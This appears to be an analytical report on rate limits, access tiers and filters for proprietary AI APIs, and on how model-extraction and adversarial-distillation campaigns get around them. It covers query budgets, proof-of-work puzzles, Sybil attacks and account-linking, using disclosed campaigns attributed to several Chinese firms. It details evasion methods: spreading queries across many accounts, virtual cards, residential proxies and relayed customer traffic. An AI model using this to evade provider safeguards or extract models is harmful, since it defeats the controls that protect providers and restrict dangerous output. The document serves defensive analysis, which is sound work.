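# Rate Limits, Access Tiers and Filters on Proprietary AI and Data Services, and How Each Is Bypassed

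## What providers protect and where the controls sit

Companies that build large AI models or proprietary databases usually keep them on their own machines and sell access. A customer's software sends queries and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). The company, or provider, limits how often each customer may send queries, decides which products each customer may use, and filters some queries and answers.

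Providers control access partly because a leading model costs far more to train than to query. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), head of a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, put the cost of training such a model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A short answer from it sells for a few cents or less. Khilar (2026) notes in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that this gap makes it attractive to collect the model's answers to well-chosen prompts and train a smaller model to imitate them. The worry predates chatbots. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017), on machine learning sold as a cloud service, describes attackers who copy a hosted model to avoid paying for future queries. Providers also control access because customers share a finite stock of machines and because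 some answers could help a user do serious harm.

### One request, from login to answer

When a programmer's software sends a request to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, it attaches a key, a secret string that identifies the employer's account. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists the ways a request can fail, which roughly correspond to the early stages of handling it. A malformed, revoked or expired key produces error 401. A valid key without permission for the requested resource produces 403, and an account that has hit its rate limit gets 429. Error 529 is unrelated to the customer and means the service is overloaded.

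The provider must first identify who is asking, because it cannot count an account's requests until it knows which account sent them. Much of this happens at sign-up. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists the evidence a provider can use: the API key, the email address, the payment card and billing address, the age of the account, and the network address from which requests arrive. The provider uses this identification to place the customer in an access tier, a class with its own price, limits, features and checks.

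A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a customer can use per unit of time. According to *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. A customer who reaches any one of these limits must wait, and the error message gives the waiting time. The limits depend on the customer's tier, and customers move up automatically as their usage grows. Both Anthropic and OpenAI apply their limits to organisations, and OpenAI also applies them to projects within organisations, so a hundred employees on one corporate account share the same allowance. Providers therefore count usage by registered customer, which may not match the people using the account.

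The firewall, here meaning a filter between user and service, controls what may be returned. It inspects requests or answers and blocks some of them, often using a classifier, a model that sorts text into classes such as allowed and blocked. It can block a request even if the key is valid and none of the allowance has been used. The provider may also hold back part of every answer. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, says that many models write out a reasoning trace as they work through a task and that developers typically obscure the full trace from users.

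Another control, the review of accumulated logs, operates after answers have been sent. CNAS counts it among the defences that developers and cloud companies already run. A provider that finds abuse in the logs can close the account, but it cannot take back the answers.

### Extraction, distillation and the contract

Model extraction means rebuilding all or part of a model from its answers to queries. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) includes both recovering the exact parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model, and building an approximation. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The two overlap, but distillation is not an attack when a company distils its own model, and an attacker can solve for a model's parameters directly without training a student.

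Most distillation is routine. Toner gives the example of Google, which distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Toner adds that academics commonly distil commercial models for research, which the industry largely accepts as long as no competing product results. CNAS points out that OpenAI sells customers tools for distillation.

The contract restricts uses that compete with the provider. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* tells customers that they own the outputs and may use them to train, for instance, a sentiment classifier or a summarisation tool, but may not train a general-purpose chatbot or help someone else to do so. However, the same article also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which, read literally, would rule out the summarisation tool too. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence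 Terms of Use Restrictions*, observe that users regularly violate such terms and doubt that the terms have much force.

Forbidden distillation is usually called adversarial distillation, though people who use the term disagree about its scope. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, applies it to any systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another. CNAS reserves it for unauthorised extraction at scale on behalf of a foreign adversary or firms under its jurisdiction. An American start-up that trained a rival chatbot on ChatGPT's answers without permission would meet OpenAI's definition but not CNAS's. The difference matters for sanctions and export law, but it matters little for controls on the request path, because a prompt shows neither the student model nor its owner's nationality. Every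 method of adversarial distillation that the Frontier Model Forum describes, including asking a model to grade another model's work and explain the grade, also has benign uses.

### Four aims and the queries they take

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they extract the model's function, its training data or its hidden prompts. For judging a rate limit, the number of answers the attacker must collect is more useful, and that number differs widely among four aims.

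**Copying a model's abilities** takes thousands of queries for a narrow skill and probably hundreds of thousands or more for a broad one. Khilar found that 3,000 well-chosen queries measurably improved a small student model on school mathematics problems. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes between 150,000 and 13 million exchanges to each of three Chinese companies. The companies may have needed more or fewer exchanges than Anthropic believes they took.

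Token counts give some sense of what these exchanges are worth. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the three companies' 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates were used in the stage of training where DeepSeek's R1 model learned to imitate good solutions. CNAS writes that even divided among the three companies, the exchanges exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude", but an even share would be only about eight to twenty times as large. At the same average length, DeepSeek's own 150,000 exchanges contained 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the dataset but would still add substantially to it.

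**Recovering exact parameters** can take very few queries or be practically impossible, depending on the model. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, computes a probability p from a list of inputs x, using weights w and a constant b that the attacker doesn't know. Its formula rearranges to ln(p/(1−p)) = w·x + b, so if the service returns p precisely, each query yields one linear equation. A model with 100 inputs has 101 unknowns, so 101 suitably chosen queries recover it completely. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces this line of attack to Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 copied linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks with a moderate number of queries. By 2024, Carlini and colleagues had recovered part of the weights of production language models.

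Toner puts the full weights of a leading model at several terabytes and says that distillation cannot steal them. A rough calculation supports this. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so an answer of 1,000 tokens carries about two kilobytes. An attacker would need about 1.4 billion such answers to collect three terabytes, even if every bit revealed something new about the weights, and almost none would.

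**Copying a database** in full takes at least N/k queries, where N is the number of records and k is the most records one answer can return. Ten million records at 100 per answer take at least 100,000 queries, and more if the answers overlap. A partial copy still has value, and a slow copy may be out of date before it is complete.

An attacker who wants **an answer that the provider withholds for safety** needs to succeed only once. If a filter wrongly lets through one attempt in a thousand, and the attempts are independent, the attacker needs a thousand attempts on average. The filter may fail much sooner if the attacker can study it, and may hold out longer if it learns from failed attempts.

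The table sets these figures against an invented allowance of 1,000 requests a day on a single account.

| Aim | Queries, roughly | Time on one account |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a narrow skill into a small model | 3,000 | 3 days |
| Copy broad abilities of a leading model | 150,000 to 13 million | 5 months to 36 years |
| Recover a logistic regression with 100 inputs | 101 | less than a day |
| Recover all weights of a leading model | more than 1 billion | thousands of years |
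| Copy ten million records, 100 per answer | 100,000 | 100 days |
| Get one withheld answer past a filter that fails once in 1,000 tries | 1,000 | 1 day |

A limit of this size would seriously hinder someone copying a leading model's abilities, provided that the copier stayed on one account. Any reduction in outputs would also tend to weaken the copy, since a student model's abilities depend in part on how many outputs its trainer obtains, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. The same limit does almost nothing to stop someone who wants one dangerous answer. Making it ten times stricter would stretch a one-day attempt to ten days, while ordinary customers would lose nine-tenths of the service. To stop that person, the provider has to rely on the firewall and on knowing who is asking.

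### The account and the campaign

The middle column of the table describes a campaign, a coordinated set of queries that one party sends for one purpose. The right-hand column assumes that the campaign runs through one account, but an attacker can use many. If each account may send B queries a day, a party with K accounts can send K × B a day without any account exceeding its limit. The three companies that Anthropic described used about 24,000 accounts for their 16 million exchanges. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account over the whole of the campaigns, or less than one day's use under the invented allowance above. Some accounts were surely busy and others idle, but the average shows that a per-account cap can do little to limit a campaign that would take a single account more than forty years.

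Content filters face the same difficulty. Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt it had seen in distillation traffic, which told the model to act as an expert data analyst and support each insight with "complete and transparent reasoning". Thousands of honest customers might write the same thing. The prompt became evidence of distillation only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow capability. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that extraction requires many individually plausible queries, so the signal may be weak in any one query but build up over a window of traffic. If the provider keeps a separate window for each account, very little signal builds up in any of them. Khilar tested per-account monitors on real chat logs, with 50 colluding accounts that each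 sent no more than a typical user. The monitors caught the campaign in at most 1% of weeks.

Key checks, tiers and rate limits apply to an account, and a firewall typically checks a single exchange, but an attacker can spread a campaign across many of both. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) defines the attacks as covert, industrial-scale campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts. A campaign can also extend beyond any one company's records. Some models are available through the developer and several cloud companies, and CNAS points out that each company then sees only a fragment of the activity. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a joint advisory by the three US agencies, accordingly recommends correlating activity across model providers,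 cloud platforms and the intermediaries that pool access to them.

The obvious remedy is to judge accounts together. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* proposed a version of this in 2017, a monitor that estimates how much of a model several colluding users could recover between them. Deciding which users belong together is hard. Fifty colluders would be 0.05% of 100,000 accounts, the population Khilar uses to represent a production service, and groups of innocent accounts also behave alike. Hundreds of students work on the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. Toner warned the Senate committee that many of the measures providers might take against distillation would probably flag legitimate activity like this and hinder normal commercial use.

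## Rate limits and query budgets: what a cap can bound

A cap on each account is the simplest control a provider has. What it can achieve depends largely on whether the count resets, and the rate limits that the large AI providers publish reset after a minute, a day or a month.

### Three ways to count

Under a fixed window, the provider counts requests within set periods and restarts the count from zero at the end of each one. Google does this with the daily quota on its Gemini models, which resets at midnight Pacific time. A customer with a quota of 1,000 requests a day can therefore send 1,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another 1,000 at 12:01 a.m., using two days' quota in about two minutes.

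A sliding window closes this gap. The provider accepts a request only if the customer has sent fewer than 1,000 in the preceding 24 hours, so no 24-hour period can contain more than 1,000. An exact version takes more memory because the provider must store the time of every request in the window. Google applies a ten-minute rolling window to one of its spending caps.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket, in which tokens are permits to make requests, not pieces of text. Each customer's bucket holds at most b permits and refills at r permits per second. Each request uses one permit and fails if none are left. Over any t seconds, the customer starts with at most b permits and gains at most rt, so at most b + rt requests can get through. The capacity b limits the size of a burst, and the refill rate r limits the long-run request rate. Anthropic notes that a limit of 60 requests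 a minute may be enforced as one request per second. With r = 1 and b = 1, at most 61 requests can get through in any minute, while a bucket with the same refill rate and b = 60 would allow up to 120.

These differences affect the load on the provider's machines but matter little for extraction. With a limit of 1,000 answers a day, a user can get at most 30,000 answers in 30 days under a sliding window, or 31,000 under a fixed window or a bucket that holds 1,000 permits.

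### What the large providers allow

In November 2026, Anthropic's lowest standard tier let an organisation send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens a minute, and receive up to 400,000 output tokens a minute. The highest of the three standard tiers allowed 13,000 requests, 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens a minute. Anthropic also caps monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the tier. Customers with individually negotiated terms have no monthly cap.

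Google counts usage by project, so creating more keys within a project doesn't raise a customer's limit. According to its July 2026 documentation, Google may limit spending to $10 per ten minutes on the lowest paid tier and $200 on the tiers above it. Separate billing caps run from $250 to $100,000 or more. A customer spending at the maximum rate on the lowest paid tier would reach the $250 cap in just over four hours.

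OpenAI sets per-minute and daily limits, approves a monthly usage limit for each organisation, and restricts how fast traffic may grow. Once a customer sends a million input tokens a minute, OpenAI advises raising traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Customers who exceed that pace may get errors even if they are within their other limits. At the advised pace, tenfold growth takes about an hour and a half.

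Whose usage is counted together can also depend on the seller. Anthropic counts usage by organisation, but according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, as of May 2026 the starting limits for Claude bought through Amazon's cloud applied to each workspace, a subdivision of an organisation.

Providers give abuse prevention as one reason for these limits, along with fair sharing and protection against accidental overspending. They mostly measure usage by how much work their machines do. For example, Anthropic doesn't count input tokens reused from a cache, so a customer who draws 80% of its input from the cache can send 10 million tokens a minute under a limit of 2 million. The answers to those requests reveal as much about the model as answers to uncached ones.

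DeepSeek's exchanges are estimated at 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens. Even if all of these had been output tokens, the per-minute limits would let a single organisation at today's lowest standard level collect them in two and a half to seven days. The spending cap would stop it much sooner. At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, the $500 cap covers 20 million tokens, which the organisation could use up in 50 minutes. The whole collection would cost $35,000 to $95,000 at that price, which a single customer with the $200,000 cap could spend within a month.

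Bulk processing has separate limits. OpenAI recommends its batch service to customers who can wait, because batch jobs don't count against the ordinary allowance. Anthropic's batch queue holds 200,000 requests at the lowest standard level, which is more than DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges. A campaign has little need for immediate answers, so the per-minute limits on live traffic may never affect it.

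### How small a lifetime budget would have to be

A rate limit of r answers a day makes a campaign of N queries last N/r days. It cannot make the campaign fail unless the answers lose their value in the meantime, perhaps because better models have come out. A lifetime budget of B answers could prevent extraction if B is smaller than N and the attacker can't obtain a second budget.

To protect a simple model, B would have to be tiny. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, solved for the weights of logistic regressions, which takes d + 1 queries for a model with d inputs. On their test datasets the attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. A clinic that ran one patient a day through such a model would send 113 queries in under four months, so a budget small enough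 to protect the model would cut off even this clinic.

Tramèr and colleagues also extracted test models they had set up on two commercial services. On Amazon's, they copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. On BigML's, they copied two decision trees, the smaller with 1,150 queries and the larger with 4,013 queries in 35 minutes.

Neural networks need more queries, but a budget doesn't separate success from failure as sharply. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a small network trained on census data, with 2,225 unknown parameters. With 11,125 queries, five per parameter, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test cases. With 1,112 queries, one for every two parameters, it still agreed on 98.2%, so a budget that low would have made the copy only slightly worse. Each answer contained five probabilities, which helps to explain why so few queries were enough.

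An attacker can also copy a model to reduce the number of queries another attack needs. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces of people in a face-recognition model's training data by querying the model directly, which would have taken about 800,000 queries for all 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries and then reconstructed the faces on their own machine. A budget of 400,000 queries would have kept the direct attack from covering all 40 people, but only a budget below 41,216 would have stopped Tramèr and colleagues from copying the model as they did.

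In the same paper, returning only the chosen label, without probabilities, multiplied the number of queries needed by up to 100. Recovering a network's exact parameters from labels is harder still. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, gave the first method whose queries and computing time both grow only polynomially with the network's size. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), by Ito, Miura and Todo, showed that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack. The attacker has to find inputs where that neuron switches off, which becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

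In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out the whole attack on small trained networks using only labels. The attacker starts with two inputs that have different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them to find a point on the boundary where the label flips. The attacker then follows the boundary until it bends, and each bend marks an input at which some neuron switches on or off. With enough bends, the attacker can solve for the weights layer by layer.

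For networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, the attack took about 5.3 billion queries. Adding two more layers of the same width increased the number of parameters by only 4% but raised the number of queries to about 106 billion. Even at 4,000 requests a minute, the larger attack would take 50 years, and a lifetime budget in the millions of queries would stop it long before it finished.

Such a budget may not stay safe, though. A label that picks one of ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits. The smaller network has about 13,500 parameters, so at 32 bits each, roughly 130,000 labels could in principle carry all of them. The attack used about 40,000 times that many queries. Nearly all of them went into collecting the bends, which Ito and colleagues identify as the step to improve.

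Most attackers don't need exact parameters. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, copied a classifier for the same kind of handwritten digits by training on both labelled and unlabelled images. Trained on 100 images labelled by the original and 100 unlabelled images, the copy classified 98.0% of test images correctly, compared with 99.4% for the original.

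| Target | What the service returns | What the attacker obtains | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Probabilities | Exact copy | 41 on average |
| Decision trees on BigML | Labels and confidence values | Exact copy | 1,150 and 4,013 |
| Network with 2,225 parameters | Probabilities | 99.96% agreement | 11,125 |
| Digit classifier with 431,000 parameters | Labels | 98.0% accuracy | 100 |
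| Digit classifier with 13,500 parameters | Labels | Nearly exact parameters | 5.3 billion |

No comparable count exists for large language models, except in special cases such as recovering the last layer from token probabilities. How much an attacker gains from each answer depends on the student model and the choice of prompts. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter model with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. As the budget grew, accuracy stayed level for plain imitation, improved slightly for one other method and fell for the remaining two. The attack experiments used a student that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. It probably had much of the tested ability from the start, so the flat results are weak evidence that 100 answers would be enough for a less capable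 student, or that 10,000 would be too few.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two attacker budgets, one for queries and one for distinct prompts. Good prompts are hard to produce. An attacker with queries to spare can send the same prompt several times and keep the best answer, whereas one who is short of queries has to choose which prompts to send. *BRIDGE* (2025) treats this choice as an optimisation problem in which the attacker has unlimited computing power but a fixed number of calls to the teacher, far fewer than the available prompts. An attacker on a tight query budget therefore drops the least useful queries first, so halving the budget would probably reduce the value of the collected answers by less than half.

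Honest customers often send as many queries as extraction takes. Khilar improved a small model at mathematics with 3,000 queries, or 100 a day for a month, which is a modest load for a company that has built a product on the API. Providers' documentation doesn't show how much a typical customer sends, but the amounts it permits are far larger than this. Dziedzic and colleagues found that the number of queries alone could not separate attackers from customers in their experiments, because both obtained equally accurate models from the same number of answers.

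### What a cap adds to the price

If a campaign needs N answers and each account can collect Q before the provider cuts it off, the campaign needs N/Q accounts, rounded up. A campaign that needs a million answers therefore needs 1,000 accounts if each has a lifetime budget of 1,000 answers. If the limit is instead 1,000 answers a day, each account can collect 30,000 in 30 days, so a campaign with a 30-day deadline needs only 34 accounts. If the attacker can wait a year, the campaign needs three.

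If an account costs c to open and allows Q answers at a price of p each, the attacker pays p + c/Q per answer. If an account costs $5 and an answer costs one cent, the million answers cost $10,000 before account costs. The lifetime budget adds $5,000, and the daily limit with a 30-day deadline adds $170. To double the attacker's bill, a provider would have to set Q to c/p, which is 500 answers over the life of the account.

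A monthly spending cap can be even weaker. If the cap is S dollars and a new account costs c dollars, an attacker who doesn't want to wait for the next month has to open a new account for every S dollars of use, which raises the bill by a fraction c/S. At $5 an account and a cap of $500 a month, the surcharge is 1%.

In the formula, the cap matters only through the ratio c/Q, so making accounts a hundred times as expensive to obtain raises the attacker's cost as much as making the cap a hundred times as strict. The more expensive account is easier on an honest customer, who needs only one and pays for it once, while a stricter cap restricts that customer for as long as the account exists. Libon and colleagues similarly describe the query budget as depending on the attacker's money, the provider's limits and the attacker's ability to get around them.

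In the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed, three companies averaged about 670 exchanges per account. If they had spread their queries evenly, a lifetime budget would have had to be below 670 per account to force them to open more accounts. A customer who sends 20 requests each working day would use up a budget of 670 in about seven weeks.

A per-account cap does stop the attack if the attacker cannot obtain N/Q accounts at any price. A provider could also set one query budget for all customers combined, which extra accounts would not increase. But legitimate queries would also use up that budget, and the provider would then have to withdraw the model.

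### Charging more for revealing queries

A provider can try to place a heavier burden on queries that look like extraction, instead of limiting everyone equally. Dziedzic and colleagues proposed making that burden computing time. A user's computer must solve a puzzle before the user can read an answer, and the puzzle gets harder as the user's past queries reveal more about the model.

The puzzle is Hashcash, an old one that Bitcoin also uses. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length, seemingly random number. The server sends a string, and the user's computer has to find an ending for it that makes the hash of the whole text begin with k zeros in binary. No known method beats trying endings one by one, which takes 2^k attempts on average. The server can check a solution with a single computation. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, so the server can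 adjust the difficulty quite finely.

To decide how hard the puzzle should be, the provider trains 50 to 250 models on its own data and compares their predictions for each query. If nearly all the predictions agree, the query is scored as revealing little. The score is higher when they disagree, as they tend to on images unlike the training data. This measure comes from differential privacy, the theory behind privacy budgets for databases. The provider adds up each user's scores and compares the total with what an ordinary user would have accumulated after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

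The table shows how many times longer it took to collect all the answers with the puzzles in place. The ratios are calculated from the times Dziedzic and colleagues report for their main experiments, using the smaller query total where they tested two.

| What the model classifies | Honest customer | Attacker with unrelated photographs | Attacker with synthetic images | Attacker with images of the right kind |
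|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.14 | 289 | 19 | 1.14 |
| House numbers | 1.03 | 40 | 4.8 | 1.03 |
| Animals and vehicles | 1.23 | 161 | 9.2 | 1.24 |

The scheme slowed down attackers who had no suitable images, but it barely affected honest customers or attackers who had suitable images. The queries of these better-equipped attackers looked to the provider like those of a customer, and in each of the three cases they produced the most accurate copy. Suitable images may be hard to collect for a specialised model, but realistic prompts for a language model are much easier to find. The vote also has no direct counterpart for language models, because free text offers no short list of labels for the models to choose from.

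Even a large slowdown can amount to only a few hours. For handwritten digits, the 289-fold slowdown turned 74 seconds into about six hours. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that faster hardware solves the puzzles sooner, and they cite an earlier argument that an attacker can spread the puzzles across many machines. An attacker who knows how the provider sets puzzle difficulty can sometimes avoid much of the delay as well. In a test on house numbers with a different version of the privacy measure, ordinary queries with unrelated photographs took almost 69 hours, while an attacker who could pick the photographs that scored lowest on that measure needed about four minutes. The resulting copy was somewhat less accurate, at 88.3% against 92.5%.

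The scheme is also vulnerable to attackers who split their queries across accounts, because the difficulty depends on each user's total cost. At the setting used in the experiments, the time needed to solve a puzzle doubles for every 93 units by which that total exceeds the ordinary level. An account 930 units over therefore faces puzzles that take about 1,000 times as long as usual. If the attacker spreads the same queries evenly over ten accounts, each is only 93 units over and its puzzles take twice as long as usual.

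Dziedzic and colleagues reply that the attacker still has to solve puzzles on every account, and that the provider could set the puzzle difficulty for each query without regard to the user's history, so that splitting queries across accounts would not reduce the attacker's work. They left building and testing this version to future work. It would also make a customer who occasionally sends an odd image solve as hard a puzzle for it as an attacker who sends nothing else.

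Providers already treat customers differently in a simpler way, by giving unproven ones smaller allowances. Anthropic may start new organisations on an evaluation tier with limits below the standard ones, which it describes as part of its defence against fraud. Google generally requires $1,000 in payments and 30 days since the first successful payment before a customer can reach its highest tier. A new account therefore starts with a small Q in the formula, and the attacker has to spend money and time on each account to increase it.

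## One party behind many accounts

The caps described so far apply per account, so their strength depends on how many accounts one party can hold. A party that poses as many users to escape a per-user limit is carrying out a Sybil attack. Douceur introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* (Microsoft Research, 2002) and argued that nobody can practically rule out such attacks unless a trusted authority ties identities to the parties behind them.

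### Why a limit per user fails without an authority

Douceur wrote about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files or do calculations for one another and no central company keeps a list of members. A computer in such a network can identify the others only by the messages it receives. It can check that two messages come from the same identity, for instance by confirming that the same cryptographic key signed both, but it can't check whether two identities belong to different parties. Without a trusted agency to vouch for newcomers, it can either test them itself or rely on members it has already accepted.

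A test that accounts belong to different parties has to demand something one party couldn't do twice at once, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit or storing a large block of random data. It must also be easy enough for the weakest honest member to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that member's resources can pass it under ρ names. Everyone has to take the test at the same moment. Otherwise, an attacker could reuse one computer to pass under any number of names, one after another.

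Relying on existing members to vouch for newcomers is no safer. If a newcomer needs q accepted members to vouch for it, an attacker who holds q identities can vouch for any number of others. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of q members. With 10,000 honest members and q = 10, that yields 1,000 identities.

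A company that sells access to a model is a central authority of a kind, since it decides who gets an account. But it usually doesn't know who controls each account, so much of the argument still applies, with money in place of computing power. If signing up costs $5 so that students can afford it, a customer with a million dollars can open 200,000 accounts. A refundable deposit works better if the provider keeps it for as long as the account exists, because a deposit returned after a week can be used to open a new account every week.

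Some programmes work like vouching, in that they rely partly on someone else's check, such as a university's. In February 2026 Anthropic said that people setting up fraudulent accounts most commonly exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations. It had tightened verification for all three.

Providers rely mostly on card issuers, phone companies, email services and the registries that allocate network addresses to identify their users. Douceur warned that an apparently unrelated change elsewhere can undermine systems that depend on such implicit authorities, and gave the example of a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses. Virtual payment cards, which can give one customer many card numbers, and disposable email addresses weaken sign-up checks in the same way.

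*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each party gets only one identity. In practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which is expensive for a service with many customers. Even a perfect check of each person would not be enough, because extraction campaigns are often run by companies, and a firm with 5,000 employees could open 5,000 accounts in real names. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), US security agencies accuse StepFun, a Chinese AI company, of pooling its employees' accounts and spreading the load among them. The check would also have to identify the organisation using each account, which few sign-up checks do.

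### The cost and life of an account

A determined party will therefore get some accounts, and the provider's realistic aim is to make each usable account expensive and short-lived. If an account costs c to obtain, sends r queries a day and lasts L days before the provider closes it, it yields rL answers and adds c/(rL) to the cost of each answer. This is the earlier formula with Q = rL. Halving an account's life raises this added cost as much as doubling the account's price.

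A campaign that wants 3 million answers a day and gets 1,000 a day from each account needs 3,000 live accounts. If accounts last 30 days, it has to open 100 new ones a day. If they last one day, it has to open 3,000. At $5 per account and one cent per answer, accounts add less than 2% to the cost of the answers in the first case and 50% in the second. Opening 3,000 accounts a day would also be much harder to hide at sign-up.

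Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes networks of fake accounts that rely on stolen credit cards, login credentials and API keys. An attacker who charges queries to a stolen card pays little beyond the cost of getting the account, so the provider's ordinary prices no longer limit the campaign.

### What the disclosed campaigns imply for a cap

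Anthropic's disclosures allow a rough estimate of r, the number of queries each account sent per day. The February disclosure covered DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* gives the letter's figures. The September report added several campaigns and gave larger figures for Alibaba.

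| Campaign, as Anthropic described it | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (February) | over 16 million | about 24,000 | not stated | unknown; about 670 in total |
| Alibaba-linked operators (June) | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June | about 26 |
| Alibaba, all observed traffic (September) | over 151 million | no total stated | May to July | unknown |
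| Alibaba, busiest day (September) | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | one day | about 860 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests (September) | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | ten days | under 6 |
| Zhipu, one processing pipeline (September) | 770,609 | 273 | ten days in June | about 280 |
| Xiaomi (September) | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days in March and April | about 13 |

The figure of 3,500 accounts is for Alibaba's busiest day only, so dividing all 151 million exchanges by it would give a misleading average. The two Alibaba totals overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so they can't be added together, and they are also hard to reconcile. The June total averages 640,000 exchanges a day. If it was complete, at least 122 million of the later total came in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Either the campaign more than tripled its pace, or Anthropic later attributed more of the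 spring traffic to Alibaba. The September report mentions two main pools of accounts, one of nearly 5,000 and another of unstated size, but doesn't explain how they relate to the 25,000 accounts in the letter.

All of the averages are below the hypothetical limit of 1,000 requests a day used in the first section. Anthropic's actual limits are far looser. Its lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests a minute, so an account could send the 860 requests of Alibaba's busiest day in 13 seconds.

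The averages understate how many requests each open account sent per day, because they assume that every account stayed open throughout. If the accounts in the June letter lasted ten days each, about 5,600 were open at any time, and each sent an average of about 115 requests a day. Some accounts were probably much busier than others, and a cap of 200 a day might have blocked some of their requests. The operators could then have moved the excess to quieter accounts.

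If the cap were cut from 1,000 requests a day per account to 100, a campaign sending 3 million requests a day would need 30,000 accounts instead of 3,000. That may be within reach, since Anthropic counted almost 25,000 accounts in one campaign. A programmer using a coding agent, which sends a request for each step of a task, could easily reach the lower cap in a morning.

Almost no cap on requests per account would have stopped the Moonshot relay. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, mostly to the Opus models, and returned Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests came from real people with real tasks, and a cap would have had to be as low as five requests a day to limit the average account.

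### Linking accounts

If a provider can work out which accounts belong together, it can apply one limit to the whole group. In its February disclosure, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and had identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing, which suggested that software was spreading one stream of requests among them. Across the three campaigns, Anthropic also compared network addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors.

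One way to combine such evidence is to draw a graph in which each account is a point and a line joins any two accounts that share something rare. Investigators can then examine the groups of joined accounts. A shared card number is strong evidence. A shared network address may be strong evidence if it belongs to a house and weak if it belongs to a large cloud company, where thousands of unrelated customers run software. Prompts built from the same unusual template add further evidence, though judging queries by their content has its own difficulties.

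The evidence for each link must be very strong, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. Khilar's test population of 100,000 accounts contains about 5 billion pairs, and the 50 colluders among them form only 1,225. A signal that wrongly links one innocent pair in a million would produce about 5,000 false links, four times the number of true ones. Requiring a second, independent signal that wrongly links one pair in a thousand would reduce the false links to about five.

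In practice, the signals that link accounts are seldom independent. Colleagues may share a payment card, an office network and working hours, so a company with several accounts can look much like a campaign. A link shows at most that accounts act together, so the provider still has to find out what they are doing and for whom.

Attackers can pay to remove the links between their accounts. Anthropic says that Alibaba's first pool of accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual cards and residential proxies, which pass traffic through home internet connections so it appears to come from ordinary households. The timing and wording of requests are probably harder to disguise, since a single program often produces them.

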